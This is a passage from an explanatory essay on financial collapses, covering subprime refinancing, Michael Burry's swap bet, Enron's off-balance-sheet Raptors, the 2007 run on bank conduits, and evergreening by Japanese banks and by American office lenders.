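Here *E*(*L*₁) is the expected profit on the first loan, *E*(*L*₂) is the expected profit on the second, and *γ* is the probability that house prices rise enough for the lender to make the second loan. Suppose a lender raises 100 at a cost of 10 over the first two years and charges the borrower 17. One borrower in five defaults, and the lender then recovers only 50. The expected profit on the first loan is 0.8 × 117 + 0.2 × 50 − 110 = −6.4. If the expected profit on the second loan is 10, the lender expects to make money overall only if *γ* is above 64%. The borrower must also return to the same lender, which Gorton believes was common, though he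 had no hard evidence.

In this example, a lender who puts *γ* at 90% expects to make 2.6 on every 100 lent, while one who puts it at 50% expects to lose 1.4 and stops lending. Other lenders' borrowers then have one fewer place to refinance, which gives those lenders a reason to stop as well. Lending to risky borrowers levelled off in 2006, fell sharply in the first half of 2007 and had almost ceased by 2008.

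### Why the loss record looked so good

While house prices were rising, a household that could not make its payments could usually sell the house or refinance, and the lender recorded a loan repaid early. Gorton reproduces figures from the bank UBS, dated November 2007, that show how much repayment of subprime loans made in 2006 depended on house prices. These are some of the states with the lowest and highest shares of overdue debt.

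| State | Average credit score | Change in house prices since the loans were made | Debt at least 60 days overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 615 | +10.0% | 7% |
| Utah | 631 | +14.7% | 8% |
| Washington | 625 | +9.1% | 9% |
| Michigan | 613 | −2.6% | 22% |
| California | 638 | −1.2% | 23% |
| Minnesota | 626 | +0.6% | 24% |

The Californian borrowers had the best credit scores of the six groups, yet they were about three times as likely to be behind on their payments as those in Wyoming. The states differed in more than house prices, as Michigan, for example, was losing jobs in its car industry. But in Minnesota, where prices had merely stopped rising, almost a quarter of the debt was overdue.

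Nationally, 18% of this debt was at least 60 days overdue. If a collapse means that at least a tenth of a year's loans are this far behind, the 2006 loans had collapsed by November 2007. Most had not yet reached the higher rate, since a two-year fixed rate from 2006 lasted until 2008, so many households had fallen behind on their original payments. The higher rate would have made things worse later, but these households had already lost the chance to solve the problem by selling or refinancing.

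Rapid growth in lending also lowered the recorded failure rate. Suppose one loan in ten fails in its second year. A lender that made 100 loans last year and 200 this year records 10 failures out of 300, a rate of 3.3%. If it makes no new loans next year, 20 of the remaining 290 fail, and the rate rises to 6.9% even though the loans are no worse. Subprime loans held in bonds grew from $81bn in 2000 to $730bn in early 2007, so throughout that period many of them were too new to have failed.

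Recorded losses took even longer to appear, because a lender must usually repossess and sell a house before it knows how much it has lost. In November 2007, when 18% of the 2006 debt was overdue, recorded losses were only 0.57% of the amount originally lent. Anyone who estimated future losses from the record up to 2006 was relying on years when rising house prices had rescued most borrowers in trouble.

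More than half of subprime refinancings between 1998 and 2007 increased the borrower's debt against the house. The economists Amir Khandani, Andrew Lo and Robert Merton compared this to a ratchet, according to a summary in TheMoneyIllusion's *The real problem was refinancing* (2009). A household can borrow more when its house gains value, but it cannot sell part of the house to repay the money when the price falls. They estimated that the effect could have cost mortgage lenders $1.5 trillion.

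Foote, Gerardi and Willen put less weight on the loans themselves. They argue that borrowers and investors were wrong about house prices, and that the design of mortgages explains this mistake no better than it explains the Dutch tulip mania. This is compatible with Gorton's account, because a mistaken belief that prices would keep rising can explain why lenders made these loans, and the loans' design explains why so many failed as soon as prices stopped rising.

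### Michael Burry's bet

Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, studied the loans by reading the documents that issuers of mortgage bonds had to file with the regulator. He began to worry about housing in 2003 but did not bet against it until 2005. In a newspaper article reprinted by RealClearMarkets as *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (2010), he explained that he had waited until lenders were offering the riskiest possible loans to the least qualified buyers, because easier credit could then push prices no higher.

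In *Missteps to Mayhem*, a lecture at Vanderbilt University, Burry (2011) said that by mid-2005, loans that required only interest payments at first often made up more than 40% of the subprime loans behind a bond, up from 10% a year earlier. Lenders were also starting to offer mortgages that let borrowers pay almost nothing each month and add the unpaid interest to the debt. The low initial payments on most of the new loans would end by 2007, so Burry expected the crisis to start by then. He gave the lecture after the crisis, but said he had made this forecast in letters to clients in 2005 and 2006.

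To profit from it, Burry wanted to buy credit default swaps on the riskier layers of subprime bonds. At first no bank would sell them to him. Deutsche Bank agreed in May 2005, and the first trades went through in early June, about two weeks before The Economist's warning. Scion eventually held swaps on about $1.8bn of mortgage bonds and $6.6bn of corporate debt, including debt issued by the insurer AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide.

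In a letter of November 2006, quoted by The Rational Walk (2010), Burry put the mortgage cover at $1.687bn. In the worst case, he expected it to shrink to nothing over three years, at an average cost of about 6% of the fund's assets a year. The cover could shrink because this kind of swap covers only the outstanding part of the bond, and households repay some of the bond whenever they refinance. If premiums averaged 2% of the original cover, they would be $34m a year, which is 6% of a fund of about $560m.

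Burry had almost finished buying mortgage cover by February 2006. House prices had slipped since the previous August, and borrowers from the summer of 2005 were defaulting early in record numbers. Yet the price of cover kept falling during 2006. Burry blames new investment products that sold large amounts of cover on subprime bonds to earn the premiums. The banks that traded with his fund, Scion, also set the prices it used to value its cover, so the fund was reporting losses on the bet while the evidence for it was getting stronger.

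Many of Scion's investors demanded their money back, and some threatened to sue. Burry put the mortgage swaps in a "side pocket", a separate account that investors cannot withdraw from until the fund sells the assets in it. This protected the bet from withdrawals like those Tiger had suffered in 1999. He also closed an office, cut salaries and laid off staff.

By December 2006 Burry was considering closing the whole fund. Instead he raised cash by selling swaps on billions of dollars of corporate debt. For many of them he received less than $1m per $1bn of debt covered. Burry estimates that these sales cost the fund billions of dollars in later gains.

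The price of insurance against mortgage losses began to rise strongly in late June 2007, two years after the first trades. The ABX indices may have contributed to the sudden rise. Before they appeared in 2006, investors had no central price for subprime risk. Gorton argues that the indices made everyone aware of the problem when they plunged in 2007. Abreu and Brunnermeier's waiting traders need a shared signal of this sort before they can sell together.

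Burry was still under pressure from investors in 2007, when he sold most of his swaps at a large profit. He sold the rest by early 2008 and closed Scion later that year. From November 2000 to June 2008 the fund returned 489% after fees, while the American share market returned almost nothing.

### How long a fund can wait

The bet was affordable in principle but hard to keep up. Suppose a fund with $500m buys cover on $1bn of mortgage bonds at 2% a year. It pays $20m a year, or 4% of its assets. If the bonds eventually lose 80% of their value, the fund receives $800m, so the bet breaks even if the chance of that outcome is 2.5% a year.

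The fund has enough cash to pay the premiums for 25 years, but its clients probably won't wait that long. If they leave once the bet has cost 10% of the fund, the fund can hold on for two and a half years. It may have much less time if the price of cover falls. Suppose that after one year new buyers pay only 1%, and the fund's contract has four years left. The fund must still pay $10m a year more than the market price, so it may have to record a further loss of up to $40m. Together with the first year's premium, which was 4% of the fund's assets, a $40m loss would bring the total to 12%, and the clients would leave after one year.

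Short selling is even harder to sustain. The table compares the swaps with a $100m short sale of house builders' shares by a fund of the same size, assuming the shares rise by 30% a year.

| Years waited | Premiums paid on the swaps | Loss on the short sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m (4% of the fund) | $30m (6%) |
| 2 | $40m (8%) | $69m (14%) |
| 3 | $60m (12%) | $120m (24%) |
| 4 | $80m (16%) | $186m (37%) |

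The losses on the short sale grow each year and have no upper limit. The short sale can earn at most $100m, if the shares become worthless, while the swaps can pay up to $1bn. The comparison is realistic for the years before 2005, when pessimistic investors had few ways to bet against mortgages directly and shares in the large house builders rose severalfold.

### Bets that came too early

Even if a fund had managed to buy mortgage cover in August 2002, when Baker published his warning, it would probably have earned little from it. House prices rose for another four years, so most subprime borrowers from 2002 had time to sell or refinance while they still could. The cover would have ended as their loans were repaid, and the fund would have had to keep buying cover on newer loans to maintain its position. At $20m a year, premiums up to June 2007 would have cost about $97m, or 19% of the fund's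 original assets.

Popular accounts of the crisis rarely mention traders who gave up before 2007, which makes the bet look easier than it was. Suppose five funds made the same bet against housing, one each June from 2002 to 2006, and each could wait two and a half years. The first three would have failed by the end of 2006, and only the last two would still have been open when the price of cover rose sharply in June 2007. Someone who looked only at those two would wrongly conclude that bears who held on were always rewarded.

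The cost of waiting could also ruin a trader who was right about subprime loans and kept the bet. Howie Hubler's trading desk at Morgan Stanley bought cover on risky subprime bonds. To help pay the premiums, it sold much more cover on mortgage securities that rating agencies considered very safe. Those securities also depended on subprime loans, and the desk lost about $9bn in 2007.

Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) made Burry the best-known example of an investor who bet on a collapse, waited, and profited. But he had started less than three years before the collapse, and he could stop investors from withdrawing the money in his mortgage bet. He couldn't do the same for much of his bet against corporate debt, and he had to sell it at almost the worst possible time.

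## Debt held off the balance sheet: Enron in 2001 and the bank conduits of 2007

Many of the subprime bonds sold before 2007 ended up in off-balance-sheet vehicles, which are entities kept outside the main accounts of the companies or banks that sponsor them. Such vehicles have ordinary uses too, and companies now use them to fund AI data centres. They can delay a collapse in two ways. Outsiders cannot see how much the sponsor may have to pay, and the sponsor need not report losses on the assets or, if it is a bank, hold much capital against them. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before lenders do.

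Suppose a company has assets of $10bn and debts of $6bn. It sells $3bn of the assets to a vehicle, which pays with $2.91bn of borrowed money and $90m from an outside investor. The company uses the $3bn to repay debt, so its accounts now show debts of $3bn and assets of $7bn, and its debt has fallen from 60% of assets to 43%. But if it has promised to cover the vehicle's losses, it bears almost the same risk as before. If the vehicle's assets lose $300m, the outside investor loses $90m and the company owes the other $210m. That loss may not appear in the company's own accounts until the vehicle has to pay its lenders.

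The $90m is 3% of the vehicle's assets. When the energy company Enron used such vehicles, American accounting rules required an independent owner to put in at least that share, keep it at risk and control the vehicle. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), from an inquiry by three of Enron's directors, sets out these rules.

### How an Enron vehicle hid losses

Some of Enron's vehicles hid debt. In 1997 Enron could not find an outside investor to put up the 3% equity needed to keep a vehicle called Chewco off its balance sheet. It financed Chewco almost entirely with borrowed money and left it out of the accounts anyway. When Enron corrected this and a similar error in November 2001, its reported debt rose by between $561m and $711m for each year from 1997 to 2000.

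Four later vehicles, known as the Raptors, hid losses. Enron owned stakes in other companies, many of which had risen sharply by early 2000, and it had to report changes in their value as profit or loss every quarter. The stakes were too large and too hard to sell for outsiders to insure them against a fall, so Enron set up its own insurer. The first Raptor, Talon, worked like this:

1. In April 2000 a partnership called LJM2 put $30m in cash into Talon. LJM2 counted as the independent owner, although Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran it.
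2. Enron put in its own shares and rights to further shares, together worth about $537m, plus a $50m promise to pay. Talon owed Enron only $400m in return, because it had agreed not to sell the shares for three years and so got them at a 35% discount.
3. Enron paid Talon $41m for the right to sell it 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each. The market price was $68, so Enron was betting that its own shares would fall.
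4. In August the two sides cancelled that contract early, and Talon paid $41m to LJM2. LJM2 had now recovered its $30m and made $11m, but Enron's accountants still treated the $30m as money at risk.
5. Talon then agreed to pay Enron for any fall in the value of investments worth about $734m, and to receive any gains.

If one of the investments lost $10m, Enron recorded the loss and a matching $10m gain on its contract with Talon, so its profit stayed the same. Enron also insured some losses after they had happened. It owned a large stake in Avici Systems, a technology company whose shares peaked at $162.50 on 3 August 2000. In mid-September, when the price was about $95, Enron and LJM2 agreed on a contract to insure the stake but dated it 3 August, which let Enron offset nearly $75m of losses.

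Talon could pay for large losses only with Enron's shares. At the start it had $617m of assets and owed $400m, which left $217m to cover losses. The table shows how that margin depended on Enron's share price, assuming that the value of Talon's rights to shares moved in line with that price.

| Change in Enron's share price | Margin for covering losses | Margin after a $200m loss on the investments |
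|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | $324m | $124m |
| None | $217m | $17m |
| Down 20% | $110m | $90m short |
| Down 40% | $2m | $198m short |

While Enron's shares rose, Talon could absorb bigger losses, which protected Enron's reported profit and so supported the share price. The arrangement would fail if Enron's shares and the investments fell together. A third Raptor was weaker still, because it held shares in New Power, the company whose share price it insured. New Power closed at $27 on its first day of trading in October 2000 and was below $10 by mid-November.

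Enron's directors had some warning. Notes on the papers for a May 2000 committee meeting describe Talon this way: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility".

### Enron's last year

Enron's investments lost value in the autumn of 2000. On 30 October the company promised to compensate Talon, which was insuring those investments, if Enron's shares fell below $81. By mid-December Talon's losses exceeded its assets anyway. Enron got through the end of the year by letting the four Raptors back one another's debts for 45 days. In March 2001 it gave them rights to more than $800m of additional Enron shares.

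| Date | Inside Enron | In the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Two Raptors cannot cover what they owe | No loss from the shortfall |
| March 2001 | The shortfall reaches $504m | A loss of $36.6m |
| September 2001 | Enron closes the Raptors at a cost of $710m before tax | Nothing until 16 October |

Enron's accountants were tracking the shortfall daily, while investors saw pre-tax profits of $1.5bn for the five quarters to September 2001, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, those profits would have been $429m.

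A few outsiders had doubts before then. The short seller Jim Chanos began betting against Enron's shares in November 2000. In March 2001 the journalist Bethany McLean asked in Fortune whether Enron was overpriced, and pointed out how hard it was to tell how the company made its money. Enron's filings mentioned the LJM partnerships but hid what the deals were for. According to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the inquiry found that managers had worked hard to tell shareholders as little as possible about the partnerships. HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board* noted that virtually no outsider knew in the spring of 2001 that the Raptors were already failing.

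On 16 October 2001 Enron announced an after-tax charge of $544m for the Raptors and a $1.2bn cut in shareholders' equity. On 8 November it said it would correct its accounts back to 1997. Rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk on 28 November, and a rival, Dynegy, abandoned a merger that might have saved the company. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, about nine months after McLean's article and less than seven weeks after the October announcement.

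Powers and colleagues write that the autumn announcements destroyed the market's confidence in Enron, but they did not investigate what caused the bankruptcy, and Fastow declined to answer most of their questions. Jeffrey Skilling, who was chief executive for part of 2001, told them that Enron could have reported the $500m loss that spring without much harm to its share price, since many companies were then losing money on technology. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, hiding the loss made it more dangerous, because investors who discovered it had reason to doubt every other figure in the accounts.

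### Banks that guaranteed their own vehicles

Large banks ran vehicles called conduits, which bought loans and bonds lasting three to five years. Conduits paid for these by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest savers' cash in safe assets and let them withdraw it at any time. Most conduits therefore had to refinance nearly all their debt every month.

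Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013) that this market had reached $1.3tn by July 2007, twice its size in early 2004. The market for Treasury bills, the American government's short-term debt, was smaller, at about $940bn.

Money market funds were willing to lend to the conduits because banks guaranteed the conduits' commercial paper. About 61% of it had a "liquidity guarantee", under which a bank would repay maturing paper unless the conduit's assets were in default. Banks usually defined default using measures that change slowly, such as the share of loans overdue, so the paper almost always matured before the assets met that definition. The guarantee therefore covered nearly every loss, but regulators treated it as covering only a temporary shortage of cash.

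Conduits let banks hold much less capital. A bank needed roughly $8bn of capital to hold $100bn of ordinary loans on its own balance sheet. Under an American rule of July 2004, it needed only $0.8bn if a conduit held the loans with a liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate from the few figures banks published that a conduit of this size earned its bank about $100m a year. Holding the full $8bn of capital would have cost about $400m a year, so the conduit would have lost money. Spain and Portugal required full capital, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

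Enron's failure had threatened the conduit business. In 2001 the body that sets American accounting standards began a review of off-balance-sheet vehicles, and later told banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets. The conduit market stopped growing for about three years. American banks avoided the new rule by selling outside investors a thin slice of each conduit's risk, typically about 0.1% of its assets. Citibank kept about $93bn of conduit paper off its balance sheet this way. After regulators confirmed the low capital requirement in 2004, commercial banks' conduit paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500bn to $900bn in less than three years.

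By January 2007 Citigroup's conduits had $93bn of commercial paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $91bn. The conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69bn, more than twice its core capital. The banks' promises to back this paper would cost them little as long as money market funds kept buying new paper.

### August 2007

Subprime defaults had been rising all year when, on 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their American mortgage bonds. Conduits had been paying about 0.1 percentage points more than the Federal Reserve's target rate to borrow overnight. Within a day, that gap had grown to 1.5 percentage points.

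Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, found that a third of commercial paper programmes suffered a run within weeks. In the 2009 version of the paper, they counted a programme as in a run if at least a tenth of its paper fell due in a week and it sold no new paper, and they kept counting it until it sold some. The share of programmes in a run rose from less than 5% before August 2007 to more than 30% in September. If collapse means that at least a quarter of programmes cannot renew their debt, this market collapsed in less than two months.

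Few programmes recovered. Earlier in the year, a programme that met this definition usually had a 20% to 50% chance of selling new paper in any given week. That chance fell below 10% in early August and was close to zero by December. Outstanding paper shrank by $190bn in August and by another $160bn by the end of the year. Lenders who stayed also shortened their loans. The share of new paper due in less than ten days rose from 66% before August to 82% in August and September, so more programmes had to seek new loans every week.

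Runs were more common among programmes with mortgage assets or weak guarantees. But in August and September lenders also left programmes that had no obvious problems with their assets or guarantees. Some lenders may not have known what they owned. In a July report, the rating agency Moody's had called structured investment vehicles, a type of conduit with only partial guarantees, "an oasis of calm". In August the bank J.P. Morgan issued a "cheat sheet" to answer investors' questions about the market.

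Most of the conduits' lenders lost nothing. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity guarantee. The banks repaid the lenders and kept the bad assets. There is no public record of the banks' total losses. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the banks and other sponsors would have lost $68bn to $204bn, and outside investors about $2bn to $5bn.

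### Why lenders leave while the assets are still worth more than the debt

Loans to a conduit fell due at different times, so its lenders did not all have to decide on the same day whether to renew. Borrowers stagger their loans this way to avoid refinancing everything at once. But it gives each lender a reason to worry that those whose loans fall due next will not renew.

Simsek (2010), in *Discussion of "Dynamic Debt Runs" by Zhiguo He and Wei Xiong*, reduces the problem to two lenders. Suppose A and B have each lent a firm $100m for two years. A's loan falls due this year and B's next year. The firm's assets earn $12m a year, which the lenders share equally. If both always renew and require a return of 5%, the assets are worth $240m and each loan is worth $120m. If either refuses to renew, the firm must sell its assets quickly for $150m. The lender whose loan is due then receives $100m,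 and the other gets the remaining $50m.

If A leaves now, A gets $100m. If A renews and B leaves next year, A gets $6m in interest and $50m from the sale, worth about $53m today. If A renews and both lenders go on renewing, A's loan is worth $120m. Let *p* be the probability that B leaves next year. A should renew only if

120(1 − *p*) + 53*p* ≥ 100

which means that *p* must be no more than about 30%. A may think the firm perfectly sound and still leave, because A suspects that B will. B faces the same choice next year and has to guess what A will do the year after. One lender who held both loans would compare $150m from a sale with $240m from keeping the firm open, and would renew.

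In *Dynamic Debt Runs*, He and Xiong (2010) extend this logic to a firm with many small lenders. The value of the firm's assets moves up and down at random, and everyone can see it. If the value falls far enough, lenders will refuse to renew their loans regardless of what they expect others to do. Just above that level, a lender knows that the value could easily drop before a new loan ends and that others would then refuse, so this lender refuses too. The same reasoning applies at each higher level until it reaches a single threshold, above which every lender renews and below which every lender refuses when their loan falls due.

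In He and Xiong's main example, loans last 37 days on average and the assets about five years. A forced sale raises 60% of what the assets are worth. Backup credit keeps the firm going for about 18 days on average once lenders start to leave. With these numbers, lenders refuse to renew when the assets are still worth 1.59 times the debt, even though a forced sale at that point would repay 95% of the debt.

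The threshold can also jump. Suppose lenders learn that a forced sale would raise only 40%. A lender who expected the others to carry on as before would raise the threshold only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.63. But each lender also has to allow for the others' adjustments, and the threshold ends up at 2.38. A firm with assets worth twice its debts would be safe before the news and face a run after it, even though its assets earned as much as before. This is one way an event like BNP Paribas's announcement can end a boom abruptly.

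In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, similar uncertainty about what others will do keeps traders in a bubble, where they profit as the price rises quickly. Lenders have more reason to leave early, because staying earns them only a little interest and they may lose much of the loan.

The model fits the early weeks of the 2007 run, when lenders left some apparently sound programmes. But it assumes that everyone can see what the assets are worth, and many conduits did not disclose what they held. It also cannot predict when a run will start, because the threshold depends on what a forced sale would raise, which nobody knows until someone has to sell. According to the version published in 2012, *Dynamic debt runs*, keeping a firm alive for a while or lengthening its loans can make runs worse if the value of its assets is very volatile.

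### Hidden debts and guaranteed debts

Concealment delays the moment when people see that a borrower is fragile, while guarantees and renewals delay the collapse after they have seen it. How to judge a forecast that missed the date depends partly on which kind of delay occurred.

Enron's shortfall existed for ten months before investors learned of it on 16 October, and the company then failed within seven weeks. The calm in the market during those ten months was weak evidence that Enron was sound, because lenders could not react to losses they did not know about. A sceptic like Chanos could suspect that something was wrong but had no due date on which to base a forecast. Anyone who waited for proof had very little time to act.

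A full bank guarantee could protect a conduit from a run even when it held mortgage bonds. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) and "securities arbitrage" programmes each had about a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage bonds, and neither usually disclosed which ones. Banks fully guaranteed the securities arbitrage programmes but gave SIVs only partial support. Covitz and colleagues found that SIVs were especially likely to suffer runs, and SIVs' outstanding commercial paper fell by about 80% between July and December 2007. Securities arbitrage programmes were no more likely to suffer runs than other programmes. A forecaster who looked only at the assets would have expected both types to fail at the same time.

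A forecaster assessing a guaranteed debt therefore also has to ask who has promised to pay and whether they can. In 2007 this was hard to tell from banks' accounts, so the conduits combined both kinds of delay. Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks with more conduit paper relative to their capital had worse share returns. They found no such link in any month from January to July 2007, although subprime defaults were already rising. In August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned about 2.3 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with none.

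Losses could take much longer to reach a bank's accounts. State Street, an American bank with $21.8bn of conduit assets, announced an after-tax loss of $3.7bn on them in 2009, almost two years after the run began.

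## Banks that extend troubled loans: Japan in the 1990s and American offices since 2022

The lenders who left the bank conduits in 2007 could usually get out within a month, and most of them lost nothing. A bank that has lent against a half-empty building can't do the same, because if it insists on repayment, the borrower defaults and the bank has to report a loss. The bank can put this off for years by renewing the loan anyway, which is called evergreening.

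### What a bank gains by waiting

Suppose a bank has lent $100bn, using $92bn of deposits and $8bn of capital, and regulators require capital worth at least 7% of its loans. A borrower who owes $4bn cannot repay on the due date. If the bank seizes and sells the borrower's buildings, it recovers $2.4bn and loses $1.6bn. The table compares this bank with a stronger one with $12bn of capital.

| Capital as a share of loans | Weak bank | Strong bank |
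|---|---|---|
| Before the due date | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| If the bank extends the loan | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| If the bank takes the loss | 6.7% | 10.8% |

The strong bank can absorb the loss. The weak bank would fall below its minimum capital requirement and have to either raise about $0.3bn from investors who had just learned of the loss or cut its other loans by about $4.6bn.

Waiting may still be a bad bet. Suppose that in two years the buildings have a 20% chance of fetching the full $4bn and an 80% chance of fetching $1.8bn. The average is $2.24bn, less than the bank could get today, so the strong bank should sell now. The weak bank has a reason to wait, because waiting lets it meet its minimum for two more years and it may never have to report a loss.

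If a bank extends a $4bn loan and also has to lend the borrower the interest, the debt grows by $200m in the first year at a rate of 5%, but by only $40m at 1%. Low interest rates therefore make it cheaper to keep troubled loans going in this way, which is known as evergreening.

### Japan's late bank failures

Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and lost roughly 60% within three years. Land prices peaked in about 1991. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) date the peak in commercial land prices to 1992 and say prices fell by about half over the next ten years. Banks held land as collateral for much of their lending.

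Some small lenders failed in the mid-1990s, but the first big national bank to fail was Hokkaido Takushoku, in November 1997. Yamaichi Securities, one of the four largest brokers, failed a week later, and the government took over two more large banks in 1998. If a banking collapse means the failure of a major national bank, Japan's came almost eight years after the peak in share prices and about six years after the peak in land prices. Share prices fell soon after their peak, so someone who bet against them in 1990 had a much shorter wait than someone who bet on bank failures.

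Accounting rules gave the banks a reason to wait. Caballero and colleagues report that a bank usually had to set aside 70% of the value of a loan it classed as "at risk". If it restructured the loan, such as by cutting the interest rate, it could move the loan to a milder class that required at most 15%. For a $4bn loan, the bank would then set aside at most $0.6bn instead of $2.8bn.

Japan's government also wanted to avoid a wave of bankruptcies and the cost of rescuing banks, so it pressed banks to keep lending to weak companies, much as China's government later did for property developers. In 1997 the finance ministry still insisted that the banks would need no public money. In February 1999 a vice minister, Eisuke Sakakibara, said the banks' problems "would be over within a matter of weeks".

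A bank that regulators allowed to overstate its capital still depended on other institutions' willingness to lend to it. Early in November 1997, Sanyo Securities, a smaller broker, defaulted on loans from other financial firms. Lenders became more cautious, and Hokkaido Takushoku failed because it could no longer raise the cash it needed. Evergreening nonetheless became even more common in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan*.

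### Which Japanese firms received more credit

Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, concluded that troubled Japanese banks lent more to weak firms to avoid reporting losses of their own. In an earlier draft (2003), they describe matching companies listed in Tokyo with each of their lenders between 1993 and 1999, which produced more than 96,000 observations, each covering one bank and one firm in one year. They estimated how the firm's health affected the chance that the bank would increase its loans to that firm. They ignored reductions, which can happen simply because a borrower repays on schedule.

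Weaker firms were more likely to get more credit. The table shows, for each type of lender, how much the odds of a larger loan rose when a firm's profit as a share of its assets was one percentage point lower. A firm's main bank is the one with the closest ties to it, and a business group is a set of companies that own shares in one another.

| Lender | Rise in the odds of a larger loan |
|---|---|
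| Main bank, outside the firm's business group | 10% |
| Main bank, in the same group | 9% |
| Other bank, in the same group | 8% |
| Other bank, outside the group | 6% |
| Insurer or other non-bank, in the same group | 7% |
| Government-controlled bank | 5% |
| Insurer or other non-bank, outside the group | 2% (not statistically significant) |

The lenders in the last row had the least reason to protect a troubled firm, and there is no clear sign that they did.

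Peek and Rosengren also compared banks whose reported capital was less than one percentage point above the minimum with banks more than two points above it. By their estimates, the banks near the minimum had only slightly higher odds of increasing a loan to a firm of average profitability and liquidity. The odds were about a quarter higher for a firm well below average on both measures, and about a tenth lower for a firm well above average. The banks near the minimum were shifting credit towards the firms least likely to repay it. Changes in a bank's own share price, a better guide to its true health, had no clear effect, which suggests that banks were protecting their reported figures.

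Between 1996 and 1998, shares in Japanese firms whose main bank had increased its loans did about 3% worse over the following year than shares in other firms. This suggests that the extra loans were generally not helping weak firms recover, which could have made them sensible. Banks' own records showed little sign of trouble. A newspaper study cited by Peek and Rosengren found that banks had classed nearly 75% of their loans to Japanese firms that went bankrupt in 2000 as sound or merely in need of monitoring.

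### Zombie firms and the harm they did

Caballero and colleagues called a firm a zombie if it survived on subsidised credit. They identified zombies by looking for firms that paid implausibly little interest. They did not use low profits as the test, because they wanted to find out whether zombies reduced profits and growth in their industries.

For each firm and year, they calculated the least interest that even an excellent borrower would pay:

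minimum interest = (short-term rate × short-term bank loans) + (long-term rate × long-term bank loans) + (bond rate × bonds)

The two loan rates were prime rates, which banks charge their best customers. The bond rate was the lowest on any convertible bond issued in the previous five years. Convertible bonds pay little interest because their owners can swap them for shares.

Suppose a firm has ¥10bn of short-term loans at 2%, ¥20bn of long-term loans at 3% and ¥10bn of bonds at 1%. Its minimum interest is ¥900m. If it paid only ¥700m, it counts as a zombie.

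By this measure, roughly 30% of the listed firms in the industries studied were zombies in the early 2000s, far more than in the 1980s. The zombies held only about 15% of the assets, so they were mostly smaller companies. The measure misses a firm whose bank makes it a new loan at a normal rate to repay an old one, which is the simplest kind of evergreening. It could also wrongly count a sound firm as a zombie if the firm had negotiated unusually cheap credit.

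Zombie firms hurt healthy competitors by keeping prices low and holding on to workers those competitors could have hired. Caballero and colleagues found that healthy firms invested less and added fewer jobs when their industry had more zombies. They estimated that investment in the 1990s was between 4% and 36% a year lower, depending on the industry, than it would have been if zombies had stayed as rare as before. The estimate is a simple extrapolation, but it suggests the delay did lasting damage to firms that had never been in trouble.

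### Weak American banks and distressed buildings

American banks were also tempted to extend troubled office loans after the pandemic. By early 2024 Americans did 28% of their work at home, compared with about 6% before 2020, so companies needed less office space. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which reduced the value of buildings and of the bonds that banks owned. Shares in listed funds that own offices fell about 40% in two years. The shares fell more than the buildings did because the funds' debt magnifies their losses, as Brown, Huther and Whitaker of the American Bankers Association point out.

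Most American commercial property loans leave a large balance to repay at the end, so many owners needed extensions. Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* ("CRE" stands for commercial real estate), studied how 22 large banks responded. These banks held about 27% of all bank loans on commercial property. The study used confidential reports that the banks file for regulators' stress tests. The reports list each loan every quarter, with the building's location, income and occupancy and the bank's estimate of the chance of default.

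Crosignani and Prazad call a loan distressed if the building's income after running costs is lower than when the bank made the loan. They call a bank undercapitalised if subtracting unrealised losses on its bonds would leave its capital below its regulatory threshold. For example, a bank that reports capital of 10% against a threshold of 7% meets the official requirement. But if its bonds have unrealised losses equal to 4% of its assets, its adjusted capital is 6%, one percentage point below the threshold.

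Their test for evergreening has the form

*Y* = *β*₁(*U* × *D*) + *β*₂*U* + *β*₃*D* + controls

Here *U* is the bank's capital shortfall in percentage points, which is negative if it has a surplus, and *D* is 1 for a distressed loan and 0 otherwise. *Y* is the outcome, such as whether the bank extended the loan that quarter. If *β*₁ is not zero, weak and strong banks differ in how they treat distressed loans relative to other loans. The controls allow comparisons between loans on the same type of building, in the same postcode and quarter, with similar income, occupancy, interest rates and time left to run.

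The table gives the 2022 and 2023 results for loans made before the pandemic. It compares a bank at the 75th percentile for size of shortfall with one at the 25th.

| Distressed loans | Average | Estimated difference at the weaker bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own estimate of the chance of default | 4.8% | 0.9 points lower |
| Share in default | 1.8% | 0.5 points lower |
| Share extended in a quarter | 2.2% | 0.2 points higher |

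Crosignani and Prazad found no such pattern for 2016–2019 or among loans made after the pandemic began, and much weaker signs of it in 2020 and 2021. They also looked at property funds that had borrowed from several banks. When a fund had lost half its market value, weaker banks put its chance of default 0.1 percentage points lower than stronger banks did, against an average of 0.8%. This is good evidence that some banks were too optimistic, because both groups were assessing the same borrowers.

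The evidence on extensions is less clear. In a version of the test that also estimates *β*₂, each extra point of shortfall went with a quarterly extension rate about 0.44 percentage points lower for other loans. For distressed loans, the estimates add up to a rate about 0.23 points lower. Weak banks therefore seem to have extended distressed loans slightly less often than strong banks did, and to have favoured troubled borrowers only in that they cut extensions to healthy ones by more.

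### New lending and the maturity wall

A bank with little capital to spare can make fewer new loans if it keeps its old ones. Crosignani and Prazad estimated this effect in two steps:

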